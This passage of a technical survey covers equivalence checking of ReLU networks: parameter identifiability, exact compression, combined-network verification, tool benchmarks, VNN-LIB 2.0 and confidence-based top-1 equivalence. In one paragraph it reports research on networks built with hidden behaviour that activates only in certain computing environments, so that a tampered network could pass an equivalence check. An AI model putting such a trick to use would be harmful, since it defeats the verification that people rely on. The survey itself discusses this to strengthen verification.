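N₂(x) = 5 ReLU(4 − x) + 0.3 ReLU(20x − 10).

N₂ has the neurons in the opposite order, with one of them scaled by 10. Both networks output 18 at x = 1, but all six of their weights and biases differ when compared position by position.

A layer of 100 neurons can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways, and each neuron can be scaled in infinitely many ways, but both changes are quick to undo. Working from the first hidden layer to the last, we scale each neuron so that its incoming weights have length 1, sort the neurons by these weights, and adjust the next layer to match. If the two networks then have identical parameters, they are exactly equivalent. If their parameters differ, the functions may still be equal, unless reordering and scaling are the only ways to change the parameters without changing the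 function.

Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, proved that a ReLU network's function sometimes determines its weights up to reordering the neurons and rescaling the weights. They consider networks with one output and at least two neurons in every hidden layer, where no layer is wider than the one before it (the inputs count as a layer). For every such architecture, they construct a network for which any other network with the same architecture that computes the same function on a bounded open region is a reordered and rescaled copy. The theorem excludes some degenerate networks, but almost all choices of weights satisfy its conditions.

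The proof recovers the weights from the function's folds, where two linear pieces meet. With two inputs, a first-layer neuron produces a fold along the straight line where its sum is 0. The position of this line determines the neuron's weights and bias up to a common factor. Folds from later layers bend where they cross folds from earlier ones. If no other fold bends at a straight fold, the layer that produced it may not be identifiable from the function alone. Phuong and Lampert therefore design their network so that each first-layer fold starts a chain containing one more fold for each later hidden layer, with each fold bending at the one before it. A fold that starts such a long chain must come from the first layer. Once they have identified that layer, they remove it and repeat the argument for the next.

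The theorem guarantees one such network for each architecture. So no other transformation preserves the function of every network, but a particular network may allow others. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 2) always outputs 0 on [−1, 1], so its outgoing weight can have any value. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) shows that the amount of freedom varies between networks with the same architecture. The network a·ReLU(wx + b) + c has four parameters but normally only three degrees of freedom, because rescaling removes one. If its neuron is inactive throughout X, only c affects the output.

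*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) proves that if two networks have the same layer widths, satisfy certain geometric conditions and compute the same function, then their weights are equal up to the order and scale of the neurons. To use this as a test, we would first have to verify the conditions, and a compressed network usually has different widths from the original. No fast test can work for all pairs unless P = NP, because exact equivalence is coNP-complete.

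### Removing neurons without changing the function

Kumar, Serra and Ramalingam (2019), in *Equivalent and Approximate Transformations of Deep Neural Networks*, make a network smaller by using neurons that are stable on X. Take the network

N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 2) + ReLU(2x + 3) + 4 ReLU(x − 1.5)

on X = [−1, 1]. The last neuron's sum is at most −0.5, so the neuron always outputs 0 and we can delete it. The second and third neurons have sums of at least 1, so both are always active. Since 2x + 3 = 2(x + 2) − 1, the third neuron's output is twice the second's, minus 1. Substituting this gives

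N′(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 2) − 1,

which has two neurons instead of four. At x = 0.5, for example, both versions output 2.

In general, we can merge an always-active neuron into others if its incoming weights w are a weighted sum of theirs, w = Σ αⱼwⱼ. If its bias is b and theirs are bⱼ, its output is

h = Σ αⱼhⱼ + (b − Σ αⱼbⱼ).

The next layer absorbs the factors αⱼ into its weights and the constant into its biases. A layer therefore never needs more always-active neurons than the previous layer has outputs. (Computers usually round the factors αⱼ, so the stored network may differ from the original by a small rounding error.)

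If all neurons in a layer are always active, the whole layer is linear and we can fold it into the next one:

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

Inactive neurons don't prevent this, because we can delete them first. If every neuron in a layer is inactive, the network's output is constant on X. This happens to both networks of the running example on [−1, 0], where they output the same constant.

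We can sometimes merge unstable neurons too. *DeepAbstract* (2020) proves that if two neurons in a layer have equal outputs on every input, we can delete one and add its outgoing weights to those of the other.

The equality is guaranteed only on X, the region used to prove stability. N and N′ agree slightly beyond X, from −1.5 to 1.5, but at x = 2 N outputs 7 and N′ outputs 5. For a digit classifier, X can be the set of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The guarantee then covers images unlike any in the training data, but it no longer applies if the software later supplies pixel values from 0 to 255. Kumar and colleagues point out that a smaller X allows more neurons to be removed, but the guarantee then covers fewer inputs.

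### Finding all stable neurons with one MILP

Proving that neurons are stable takes the most computation. An exact answer can take two MILPs per neuron, one for the maximum of its weighted input sum and one for the minimum, so a network with two hidden layers of 800 neurons could need 3,200 MILPs. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses a single MILP instead.

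Their algorithm relies on the fact that one input shows the phases of all neurons at once. It keeps a list P of neurons that no input so far has made active, and a list Q of neurons that no input so far has made inactive. The MILP has the usual phase variable zᵢ for each neuron (1 if active) and looks for an input that produces as many unseen phases as possible:

maximise the sum of pᵢ over P plus the sum of qᵢ over Q
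subject to 0 ≤ pᵢ ≤ zᵢ, 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ 1 − zᵢ and x in X.

Each solution with a value above 0 removes at least one neuron from P or Q. When the solver proves that the maximum is 0, the neurons still in P are inactive for all inputs in X, and those still in Q are active for all of them.

For the network N above, the input x = 1 makes the first three neurons active and the fourth inactive. At x = −1, only the first neuron changes, becoming inactive. P then contains only the fourth neuron, and Q contains the second and third. The maximum is now 0, so these three neurons are stable.

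Before the MILP starts, the program shortens the lists by running the training images through the network, which takes a few seconds. While the solver runs, the program evaluates the network on the input values from the solver's LP relaxations. Each evaluation gives a feasible solution of the MILP and may reveal new phases.

Serra and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Their networks ranged from two hidden layers of 100 neurons to five layers of 100 or two layers of 800. Ordinary training left almost nothing to remove. An L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the quantity that training minimises, made more neurons stable. The averages for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons were:

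| L1 penalty | Accuracy | Neurons removed | Connections removed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.92% | 0% | 0% | 3.4 s |
| 0.0001 | 98.12% | 3.4% | 6% | 3.5 s |
| 0.0002 | 97.91% | 18% | 31% | 3.5 s |
| 0.0003 | 97.64% | 24% | 40% | 3.8 s |

A penalty of 0.0002 had almost no effect on accuracy here and made nearly a third of the connections unnecessary. On CIFAR-10, the algorithm removed up to 56% of the connections from networks trained with a penalty that had not lowered their accuracy. It was a median of 83 times faster on MNIST and 183 times faster on CIFAR-10 than an earlier method that solved separate problems for each neuron.

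Much larger networks take longer than these few seconds. Serra and colleagues stopped increasing the size when most runs for a digit architecture exceeded three hours, and their averages leave out runs that timed out. Restricting X to digit images whose pixel values add up to between 15 and 320, the range observed in the data, reduced the geometric mean time by 17.7%.

Treating every neuron that kept one phase on all training images as stable avoids the MILP but does not guarantee an equal network. In an experiment with this shortcut, between 0.6% and 1.2% of the neurons treated as stable changed phase on the test images.

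The size of a weight is a poor guide to whether its connection is necessary. In N, the neuron we deleted had the largest outgoing weight. Serra and colleagues removed some connections that magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights first, would have reached only after deleting about 99% of the network.

### Subtracting one network from another

Exact compression proves equality only for networks that the procedure itself produces. To compare two given networks, Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, convert each into a typed affine decision structure. This is a decision tree in which each inner node tests a linear inequality and each leaf holds a linear function of the inputs. Identical subtrees can share one copy. The running example gives two very small structures:

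- R: if x ≥ 0, output (x, 0.5); otherwise output (0, 0.5).
- T: if x ≥ 0.1, output (x − 0.1, 0.5); otherwise output (0, 0.5).

The conversion branches at every ReLU, like geometric path enumeration, but the decision structure keeps every region for later questions.

To subtract T from R, the program replaces each leaf of R's structure with a copy of T's structure and stores the difference of the two linear functions at each new leaf. It then deletes paths that no input can follow, such as x < 0 followed by x ≥ 0.1. In the example, this leaves the same three regions and differences as path enumeration. The networks would be exactly equivalent if the difference were 0 throughout every leaf. Since it is not, the result shows where they differ and by how much.

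One function can have many decision structures, so checking whether the two structures are identical would not be enough to decide whether the networks are equal. Binary decision diagrams, which represent functions of true-or-false variables, avoid this problem by testing the variables in a fixed order. Schlüter and colleagues decided against a fixed order because it would typically make the size of the structures doubly exponential in the number of neurons.

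The same operations can decide the other notions of equivalence. For outputs r and t, the expression

ReLU(r − t − ε) + ReLU(t − r − ε)

is 0 everywhere exactly when the two never differ by more than ε. For top-1 equivalence, the program adds nodes that find the highest output, so that the leaves hold classes instead of linear functions.

Schlüter and colleagues tried this on two small networks trained to output about 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and about 0 when both are 0 or both are 1. For inputs between 0 and 1, the outputs differed by more than 0.3 in only eight regions, all near the centre of the input square. When they turned the outputs into classes with a threshold of 0.5, the networks agreed at the centre, where their outputs differed most, and disagreed mainly along the class boundaries.

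The time to subtract one structure from another grows with the product of their sizes. The main difficulty is building the structures, because each can be exponentially larger than its network. *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues, 2023) reports sizes for digit classifiers with five layers of ten neurons, on a small region around one image. Each classifier took as input a few numbers computed from the image. With two inputs the structure had 51 nodes, and with six it had about 4,600. These were robustness checks on single networks, but they suggest how quickly a comparison would grow. Subtracting two structures of 4,600 nodes could produce about 21 million nodes before any deletions. Six inputs were also too few for good accuracy, which was about 74% compared with 91% on the full images.

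Keeping the regions can save time if an engineer has many questions about the same networks. Böing, Howar and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with DSE*, tested this on an equivalence problem with 38 ReLU neurons. Their program took 15 hours on a 72-processor server to list all feasible paths, and then about five and a half minutes to check equivalence on them. Without the list, the SMT solver MathSAT took 43 minutes and Z3 took 5.9 days. If later questions took as long as this one, the list would save time over MathSAT only from the 24th question onwards. Böing and colleagues call their implementation very unoptimised, and a faster one seems possible, given how quickly the star-set program by Bak and colleagues enumerated the paths of a larger network.

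## Running general verifiers on a combined network, and how the tools compare

Most neural network verifiers check one property of one network. They can still decide equivalence if we join R and T into a single network that takes one input and outputs a comparison of their results. Equivalence is then a property of the combined network's output range.

### Building the combined network

The first hidden layer of the combined network contains the first-layer neurons of both R and T, which all read the same input x. In later hidden layers, each neuron receives values only from its own network, because the weights between R and T are set to 0. If one network has fewer hidden layers, extra neurons with weight 1 and bias 0 carry its last hidden outputs forward. Those outputs are never negative, so the extra ReLUs leave them unchanged.

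The last layer does the subtraction. If R's output layer computes Ah + a from its last hidden outputs h, and T's computes Bh′ + b from h′, the combined network outputs

d = Ah − Bh′ + (a − b).

To prove ε-equivalence in L∞, the verifier has to show that every entry of d stays between −ε and ε. For L1, one more hidden layer computes |dᵢ| as ReLU(dᵢ) + ReLU(−dᵢ), and the output layer adds these up. In the running example, the hidden layer computes h = ReLU(x) and h′ = ReLU(x − 0.1), and the outputs are d₁ = h − h′ and d₂ = 0.

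For top-1 equivalence, the combined network's last layer outputs the differences between class scores within each original network. In the example, these are r₁ − r₂ = h − 0.5 and t₁ − t₂ = h′ − 0.5, and the networks disagree wherever one is positive and the other negative. At x = 0.55, they are 0.05 and −0.05. If a verifier accepts only a limit on a single output, one more ReLU can combine the two sign conditions into one output, because min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). The value min(h − 0.5, 0.5 − h′) is positive exactly where R predicts class 1 and T predicts class 2. Its maximum is 0.05, at x = 0.55.

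### How Marabou and α,β-CROWN would treat the example

Marabou is an SMT-style solver for neural networks, based on Reluplex. It first solves the linear part of the problem, with each ReLU relaxed to h ≥ 0, h ≥ s and an upper bound on h. It then checks the solution against the exact ReLU constraints and tries to repair any violations. If repairs keep failing at a neuron, Marabou splits the problem into two cases, one for each phase of that neuron.

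Suppose we ask Marabou for an input with h − h′ ≥ 0.2. The linear part has the solution x = 0, h = 0.2, h′ = 0, but ReLU(0) is 0, so h is too high. Raising x to 0.2 would make h correct, but then h′ must be at least 0.1 and h at least 0.3, which is 0.1 too high. Further repairs fail in the same way, so Marabou splits on R's neuron. As in the MILP search, neither phase then allows a gap above 0.1, so T's neuron needs no split.

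α,β-CROWN doesn't need an LP solver for most of its work. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two linear functions and works backwards from the output until it has a bound that is linear in x. For the example, it uses

h ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h′ ≥ α(x − 0.1),

where the second inequality holds for every α from 0 to 1. Together they give

h − h′ ≤ (0.5 − α)x + 0.5 + 0.1α.

On [−1, 1] this bound is 1 for α = 0 and 1.1 for α = 1. α,β-CROWN adjusts α by gradient steps, and the best value, α = 0.5, gives 0.55. The LP relaxation in the MILP method gave the same bound. If the bound is too weak, α,β-CROWN splits on a neuron and bounds both branches. After a split on R's neuron, the bound is at most 0 on the inactive branch with α = 0, and 0.1 on the active branch with α = 1.

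The β in the name stands for a second set of adjustable numbers, which add the condition that defines a branch to the bound. On the branch where R's neuron is inactive, h is 0, so the opposite difference, h′ − h, is at most 0.45x + 0.45. This bound reaches 0.9 at x = 1, although the branch only allows x ≤ 0. For β ≥ 0, −βx is never negative on this branch, so we can add it to the upper bound, and β = 0.45 lowers the maximum to 0.45.

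These computations are mostly matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can bound many branches at once. Ladner and colleagues write that α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes (extra linear constraints that tighten a relaxation) and switches to a MILP for smaller networks.

### What the verifier loses by joining the networks

Interval arithmetic on the combined network loses the information that R and T share the same input. Bounds that are linear in x preserve part of it. According to Teuber and colleagues, if a program encloses each network in its own zonotope and subtracts the two, the terms that depend on the input largely cancel. But each ReLU has its own approximation error, and the errors of both networks add up. In the running example, these errors prevented the zonotopes from proving ε = 0.2 without a split, because the subtraction does not account for the two neurons always moving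 together.

With more neurons, this can take a great deal of computation. Let R be the sum of ReLU(xᵢ) over 20 inputs and T the sum of ReLU(xᵢ − 0.1), with every input between −1 and 1. Their outputs differ by at most 2. The linear bounds allow a gap of 0.55 for each pair of neurons, or 11 in total, and each split lowers the total by at most 0.55. Proving a tolerance of 2.1 therefore takes at least 17 splits on every path in the search, which makes more than 130,000 branches. A method that compares the neurons pair by pair, like QEBVerif's layer-by-layer analysis, needs no splits, because it limits the gap in each pair to 0.1 and the total to 2.

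Paulsen and colleagues, who built ReluDiff, rejected combined networks because of this build-up of error. Habeeb and Prabhakar challenged that view in *Approximate Conformance Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2024). There are good practical reasons to agree with them, since a combined network needs no new verifier, allows R and T to have different structures, and benefits from every improvement to general tools. Teuber and colleagues compared both kinds of tool directly on the same pairs of networks.

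### The comparison on collision-avoidance and digit networks

Their own tool, VeryDiff, passes zonotopes through both networks and carries along a third that bounds the difference between corresponding neurons. It is sound but not complete. The other four tools are complete. In each pair, T was a pruned version of R, sometimes with further training. The digit queries covered small changes to an image, either to all its pixels or to a few chosen ones. For ε-equivalence, the tools settled these numbers of queries:

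| Tool | Collision avoidance, proofs | Collision avoidance, counterexamples | Digits, proofs | Digits, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | – | – |

(A dash means that the comparison gives no result.)

The results support both sides of the dispute. The general verifiers proved far more collision-avoidance pairs than the two complete tools designed for equivalence, so using a combined network clearly works. But VeryDiff proved twice as many digit pairs as α,β-CROWN. It was also faster, by a median factor of about 15 on the collision-avoidance queries that both tools settled. The corresponding factor for digits was 517, but Teuber and colleagues warn that this figure may be exaggerated because α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time there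 refining bounds on individual neurons.

VeryDiff's advantage on proofs comes mainly from its difference bounds. With them, it certified 1,430% more digit queries, which implies that it certified only about 23 without them. α,β-CROWN proved 175 without difference bounds, so better relaxations and faster branching can make up for much of the disadvantage of using a combined network.

The tested pairs favour VeryDiff, because pruning leaves many weights nearly unchanged. Teuber and colleagues expect its lead to shrink as the two networks' weights differ more, and their comparison is little evidence of how it would perform on a student network with a different structure. The lead also depends on the type of equivalence. The difference bounds slowed VeryDiff down for top-1 equivalence, but they help if T only has to match R where R is confident.

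On the digits, α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples and VeryDiff found 62. Teuber and colleagues suspect the difference comes from α,β-CROWN's adversarial attacks, which follow the network's gradients towards a violation. NNEquiv found 103 counterexamples on the digits but proved no equivalences. On collision avoidance, VeryDiff found slightly more counterexamples than α,β-CROWN.

Under a time limit, completeness was a poor guide to which tool would give an answer. NNEquiv would have settled every digit query eventually, but a user who has to stop it early learns no more than from an incomplete tool that reports "don't know". Completeness helps more when a query is important enough to run for days, or when the true gap is so close to ε that an approximate bound may never separate them. An engineer can also run both kinds of tool side by side. VeryDiff and α,β-CROWN together settled at least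 352 + 110 = 462 digit queries, while VeryDiff alone settled 414.

### Queries over two networks

Until recently, the standard input format for verifiers left no choice about joining the networks. VNN-LIB 1.0, the language in which users write properties, assumed one network with one input and one output. Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out its theory. A query can now declare several networks and state conditions that connect them. For the running example with ε = 0.2, it would contain:

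```
(declare-network R
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(declare-network T
  (isomorphic-to R)
  (declare-input U real [1])
  (declare-output V real [2]))
(assert (== X[0] U[0]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (or (>= (- Y[0] V[0]) 0.2)
            (>= (- V[0] Y[0]) 0.2)))
```

The first assertion gives both networks the same input, and the last requires their first outputs to differ by at least 0.2. The second output is constant, so the query omits it. If the solver reports that no input satisfies all three assertions, the networks are equivalent.

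The "isomorphic-to" line declares that T has the same structure as R but may have different weights, as after retraining or quantisation. A merged file hides this correspondence. With the declaration, a solver can carry bounds over from one network to the other, which Roy and colleagues expect to improve efficiency drastically. They also object to merging because the verifier then checks a different file from the one the engineer deploys.

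Some quantised pairs are still a problem because the format lets isomorphic networks use different number types, such as 32-bit and 16-bit, but doesn't allow comparisons between values of different types. A user can get around this with the type "real", as above, but the proof is then about idealised networks.

The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark in the new format called isomorphic_acasxu, after the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Ladner and colleagues do not describe it, but the name suggests that each of its 50 queries compares two such networks with the same structure. The time limits average about 100 seconds per query. Four tools settled at least one:

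| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 |

α,β-CROWN settled every query, so the benchmark is already too easy to measure further progress by the best tool. PyRAT's developers credit zonotopes that track relations between inputs and networks for their results on the new kinds of query. Vibecheck, which came second in the competition overall, is a verifier that its developers had Claude Code write over two months.

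Teuber and colleagues had proposed adding difference bounds to general verifiers such as Marabou. The new format gives a solver the information it needs to add them. A verifier that combined difference bounds with α,β-CROWN's branching and attacks might do better than either tool in the earlier comparison.

### Real numbers and deployed networks

Even if a verifier computes exactly, its proof about a network in real-number arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network, because floating-point results depend on the order of operations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity add that this order can change from run to run when many processors share the work.

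A small change to the running example shows how far a deployed network's outputs can be from the real-number ones. Let T be a copy of R with the extra term

g = 1 − ((2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴)

added to its first output. In real arithmetic g is 0, so T and R are exactly equivalent, and 64-bit arithmetic gives 0 too. A 32-bit number cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴, so g becomes 1 if the software adds the terms in this order. On such a system T's first output is too high by 1 at every input, and T always predicts class 1.

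Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that switches on only in a particular computing environment, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. An attacker who supplies the replacement network could use the same trick to pass an equivalence check. They also prove that the bounds computed by the usual sound techniques, including interval arithmetic, don't necessarily contain the outputs of a deployed network.

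If nobody has tampered with the network, a margin for rounding may be enough. Suppose rounding changes each network's output vector by at most η in the chosen norm. By the triangle inequality, a real-number proof with tolerance ε − 2η then guarantees that the deployed outputs differ by at most ε. It is hard to find an η that holds for every order of operations the system might use. Top-1 equivalence has no tolerance to reduce, and near a tie even two copies of the same network can predict different classes on different machines. Fixed-point arithmetic, which some quantised networks use, is easier because its rounding errors have known limits.

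VNN-LIB 2.0 makes the assumption of exact real arithmetic explicit. Anyone who writes a query with the type "real" lets the solver ignore floating-point effects and accepts that the result may not hold for the network when it runs.

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. Some of these were failures to supply a valid counterexample rather than false proofs. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for solvers to output proofs that another program can check.

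### How large the networks can be

In the experiments described so far, the largest pair with a complete proof has 5.6 million parameters in each network, but Z3 compared a classifier with an identical copy. For networks whose weights differ, the most solid results are for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have about 13,000 parameters each. A combined network has 600 ReLUs. Zhang and colleagues tested QEBVerif on digit classifiers with up to 1,024 hidden neurons, on small regions around single images.

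Size alone is a poor measure of difficulty. A competition benchmark called Relusplitter makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes, by making stable neurons unstable. Conversely, general verifiers can handle very large single networks when the input region is small enough. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, with an average time limit of 20 minutes per property. The combined-network route could plausibly work for large image classifiers on tiny regions too, but it would introduce approximation errors from both networks.

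Transformers are harder to verify. We can join two of them in the same way, but their attention layers use softmax and products of variables, so the combined network has no finite set of linear pieces to enumerate. α,β-CROWN can split on these functions too, but the usual argument that the search must end doesn't apply.

The competition's results for single vision transformers suggest how large a network current tools can handle. The two networks have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. Their designers shrank them for verification and replaced one type of layer with a simpler one. When every pixel could change by at most 1/255 of its range, α,β-CROWN proved that the predicted class stayed the same for 123 of 200 images. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. The designers had already removed images for which an attack found a counterexample, so the benchmark is unlikely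 to expose a false proof. A language model with seven billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large as these networks.

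## Top-1 equivalence only where the reference network is confident

Pruning almost always shifts a network's class boundaries a little, and any input between the old and new boundaries is a counterexample to top-1 equivalence. In the running example, R switches to class 1 at x = 0.5 and T at x = 0.6, so they are not top-1 equivalent on any region that includes inputs between these points. Teuber and colleagues concluded in 2024 that top-1 equivalence is typically impossible to prove on large parts of the input space. They proposed a weaker property, δ-top-1 equivalence, which requires T to match R's class only where R is confident.

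### What small regions leave out

The usual alternative is to shrink X to a small box around a known input. A proof on such a box covers slight distortions of that input, which is useful if an attacker might tamper with it, but rarely covers the inputs a network will receive in use.

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) measured distances between the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*. Any two images of the same digit differ in at least one pixel by considerably more than 0.05 of the pixel's range, which is the most that any box for these images allowed in the 2021 verification competition.

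Larger boxes don't solve the problem. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) shows an image of a 1 that is 0.5294 from the nearest training image but only 0.2 from an image the network misclassifies. This example is about one network's robustness, and two networks could in principle make the same mistakes. But if R predicts several classes in a box, the box contains part of R's class boundary, and T would need exactly the same boundary there to be top-1 equivalent.

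Geng and colleagues instead define a region by the phases of neurons. They select the neurons that have the same phase for at least 99% of a digit's training images, and include every input that produces these phases. For the digit 1, Marabou proved that the network classifies all such inputs as a 1. The region contains 84% of that digit's test images, while boxes around training images contained none. An equivalence check could use a region like this as X, because R predicts only one class on it and a slightly shifted decision boundary need not produce a counterexample.

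### A linear condition for confidence

The idea of using confidence comes from *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024). The paper checks whether a single network gives the same class to all inputs near any input that it classifies with high confidence. The network may change class wherever its confidence is low. Teuber and colleagues applied the idea to two networks that receive the same input.

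Let pᵢ(x) be R's softmax probability for class i, and let δ be a threshold with 0.5 ≤ δ < 1. T is δ-top-1 equivalent to R on X if the networks are top-1 equivalent on all inputs in X where some pᵢ(x) is at least δ.

Softmax contains exponentials, which LP and MILP solvers cannot handle, so Teuber and colleagues replace the confidence condition with a linear one. If class i has probability at least δ, every other class j has at most 1 − δ, so R's logits satisfy

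rᵢ − rⱼ ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.9 the required gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. With two classes, the other class has all the remaining probability, so the condition is exact. With more classes, it also includes inputs on which R is less confident than δ. The worst case is when all the other classes are exactly at the permitted gap. For ten classes and δ = 0.9, the exponentials are then in the ratio 9 to 1 for each of the nine other classes, and R's confidence is 9/(9 + 9) = 0.5. In general the lowest confidence included is

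δ / (δ(2 − n) + n − 1).

| δ | Required gap | Lowest confidence, 2 classes | 5 classes | 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

At δ = 0.5 the required gap is 0, so the check is the same as for plain top-1 equivalence. As δ approaches 1, the linear condition's error approaches 0. Athavale and colleagues approximated softmax with 35 linear segments, and their error bound is the same at every threshold. For ten classes their bound is slightly above 0.5, while the linear condition's error reaches 0.5 only at its worst threshold, δ = 0.75.

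The complete methods need little change to use this condition. An SMT formula or a leaf check in path enumeration gains one inequality for each class other than R's top class. The MILP of Kleine Büning and colleagues already requires R's highest output to exceed the others by a small margin μ, so the only change is to set μ to ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

By the margin argument, a proof of ε-equivalence in the L∞ norm also proves δ-top-1 equivalence whenever ln(δ/(1 − δ)) is greater than 2ε. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses the same bound on margins to transfer robustness guarantees from a pruned network to the original.

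### Which answers are conclusive

Every input on which R's confidence is at least δ satisfies the linear condition. So if T matches R on every input that satisfies the condition, the property holds.

A counterexample still has to be checked by running R on it and computing the true softmax confidence. If the confidence is at least δ, the counterexample is genuine. If it is only 0.6 and δ is 0.9, the property fails for thresholds up to 0.6 but remains undecided for 0.9. Even a complete solver can therefore end without an answer when there are three or more classes.

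Athavale and colleagues studied a three-class network that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They asked whether changing only a person's recorded ethnicity could change the predicted class. They proved that it could not when the network's confidence was above 0.999, and found a counterexample with a true confidence of 0.969. Their method gives no answer between these two values.

Raising the confidence threshold δ only removes inputs from the comparison, so a property that holds at one threshold also holds at every higher one. Athavale and colleagues used this to find the lowest provable threshold by binary search. For two networks with two classes, a MILP could find the lowest threshold in a single run by maximising R's margin over all inputs on which the networks predict different classes.

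### The running example, multiplied by 10

Multiplying both networks' outputs by 10 gives R(x) = (10 ReLU(x), 5) and T(x) = (10 ReLU(x − 0.1), 5). The two networks still predict different classes for x between 0.5 and 0.6. R's logit gap there is 10x − 5, which is below 1, so its confidence stays below 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.731. The pair is therefore δ-top-1 equivalent at δ = 0.9. It is not equivalent at δ = 0.7, because at x = 0.59 R predicts class 1 with a confidence of about 0.711, while T predicts class 2 with outputs of 4.9 and 5.

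At δ = 0.9, the guarantee covers inputs below about 0.28 and above about 0.72, which make up 78% of X. Li and colleagues also exempt a share of X in their volume-based test, but that share can lie anywhere in X, including where R is confident.

The original pair, without the factor of 10, also passes at δ = 0.9, but only because R's confidence never exceeds 0.62. The comparison therefore includes no inputs, and any other network would pass too. With a factor of 100, R's confidence on inputs between 0.5 and 0.6 reaches 0.99995, and the pair fails even at δ = 0.9999. All three versions predict the same classes, so the result depends heavily on the scale of R's logits.

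### Order matters

δ-top-1 equivalence is reflexive, but it is neither symmetric nor transitive. Three networks with constant outputs show this for δ = 0.9:

| Network | Outputs | Class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0) | 1 | 0.993 |
| B | (0.1, 0) | 1 | 0.525 |
| C | (0, 5) | 2 | 0.993 |

B is equivalent to A because both predict class 1. C is equivalent to B because B is never confident enough for any input to be compared. But C is not equivalent to A, so the relation is not transitive, and B is not equivalent to C, so it is not symmetric.

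The relation is not symmetric, so a system that runs only T needs the check with the two networks swapped. If R is δ-top-1 equivalent to T, then R would give the same class as T whenever T's confidence is at least δ.

### Complexity

Finding a violation is NP-hard. To prove this, Teuber and colleagues reuse their construction for plain top-1 equivalence, with a gap of at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)) between the two outputs of the reference network R. This gap makes R's confidence at least δ on every input, so the threshold exempts no input.

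An LP cannot express the softmax condition, so the phases of the neurons no longer serve as a certificate, and the proof establishes hardness but not membership in NP. For fixed phases, the inputs on which R gives class i a probability of at least δ form a convex set, so a numerical solver can approximate the largest violation as closely as needed. The obstacle is that the solver may still be unable to distinguish a tiny violation from none.

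Exponentials inside a network are a more serious problem. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) considered networks with activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh. They proved that an algorithm for verifying all such networks exists only if Alfred Tarski's open problem about real numbers with exponentials has a positive answer. Their result doesn't directly apply to ReLU networks with a single softmax at the end.

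### Why difference bounds help

Suppose VeryDiff's difference bounds imply that the gap between two classes' logits changes by at most b from R to T. For plain top-1 equivalence, R's gap is at least 0, so T's gap is at least −b, which is not enough to prove that T agrees with R. If R's gap must be at least 2.2, T's gap is at least 2.2 − b, so T must agree whenever b is at most 2.2.

In the example with the factor of 10, the logit gaps differ by at most 1, which proves the property at δ = 0.9 without any split. Enclosing each network in its own zonotope is not enough, because T's first output could then be as low as about 1.5 where R's is above 7.2.

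### Particle jets at CERN

Teuber and colleagues tested the property on networks that sort particle jets from the Large Hadron Collider into five classes. The collider produces data so quickly that networks filtering it must be very small. The team trained four networks with 16 inputs and 40 to 160 hidden neurons, then pruned 10% to 50% of the neurons and retrained briefly, which gave 40 pairs. For each pair, they tried boxes based on 0.1 to 3 standard deviations of the inputs, and eight thresholds from 0.5 to 1 − 10⁻⁷. This made 1,600 queries, each limited to ten minutes.

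VeryDiff certified 77 queries and α,β-CROWN certified 18. Another 1,427 queries had genuine counterexamples. Many of these are unsurprising, because 17 of the 40 pruned networks were too inaccurate to be worth deploying, with an accuracy below 57% compared with about 75% for the originals.

The looseness of the linear condition left only ten queries undecided. The first counterexample was spurious in 62 queries, but further search found a genuine one in 52 of them.

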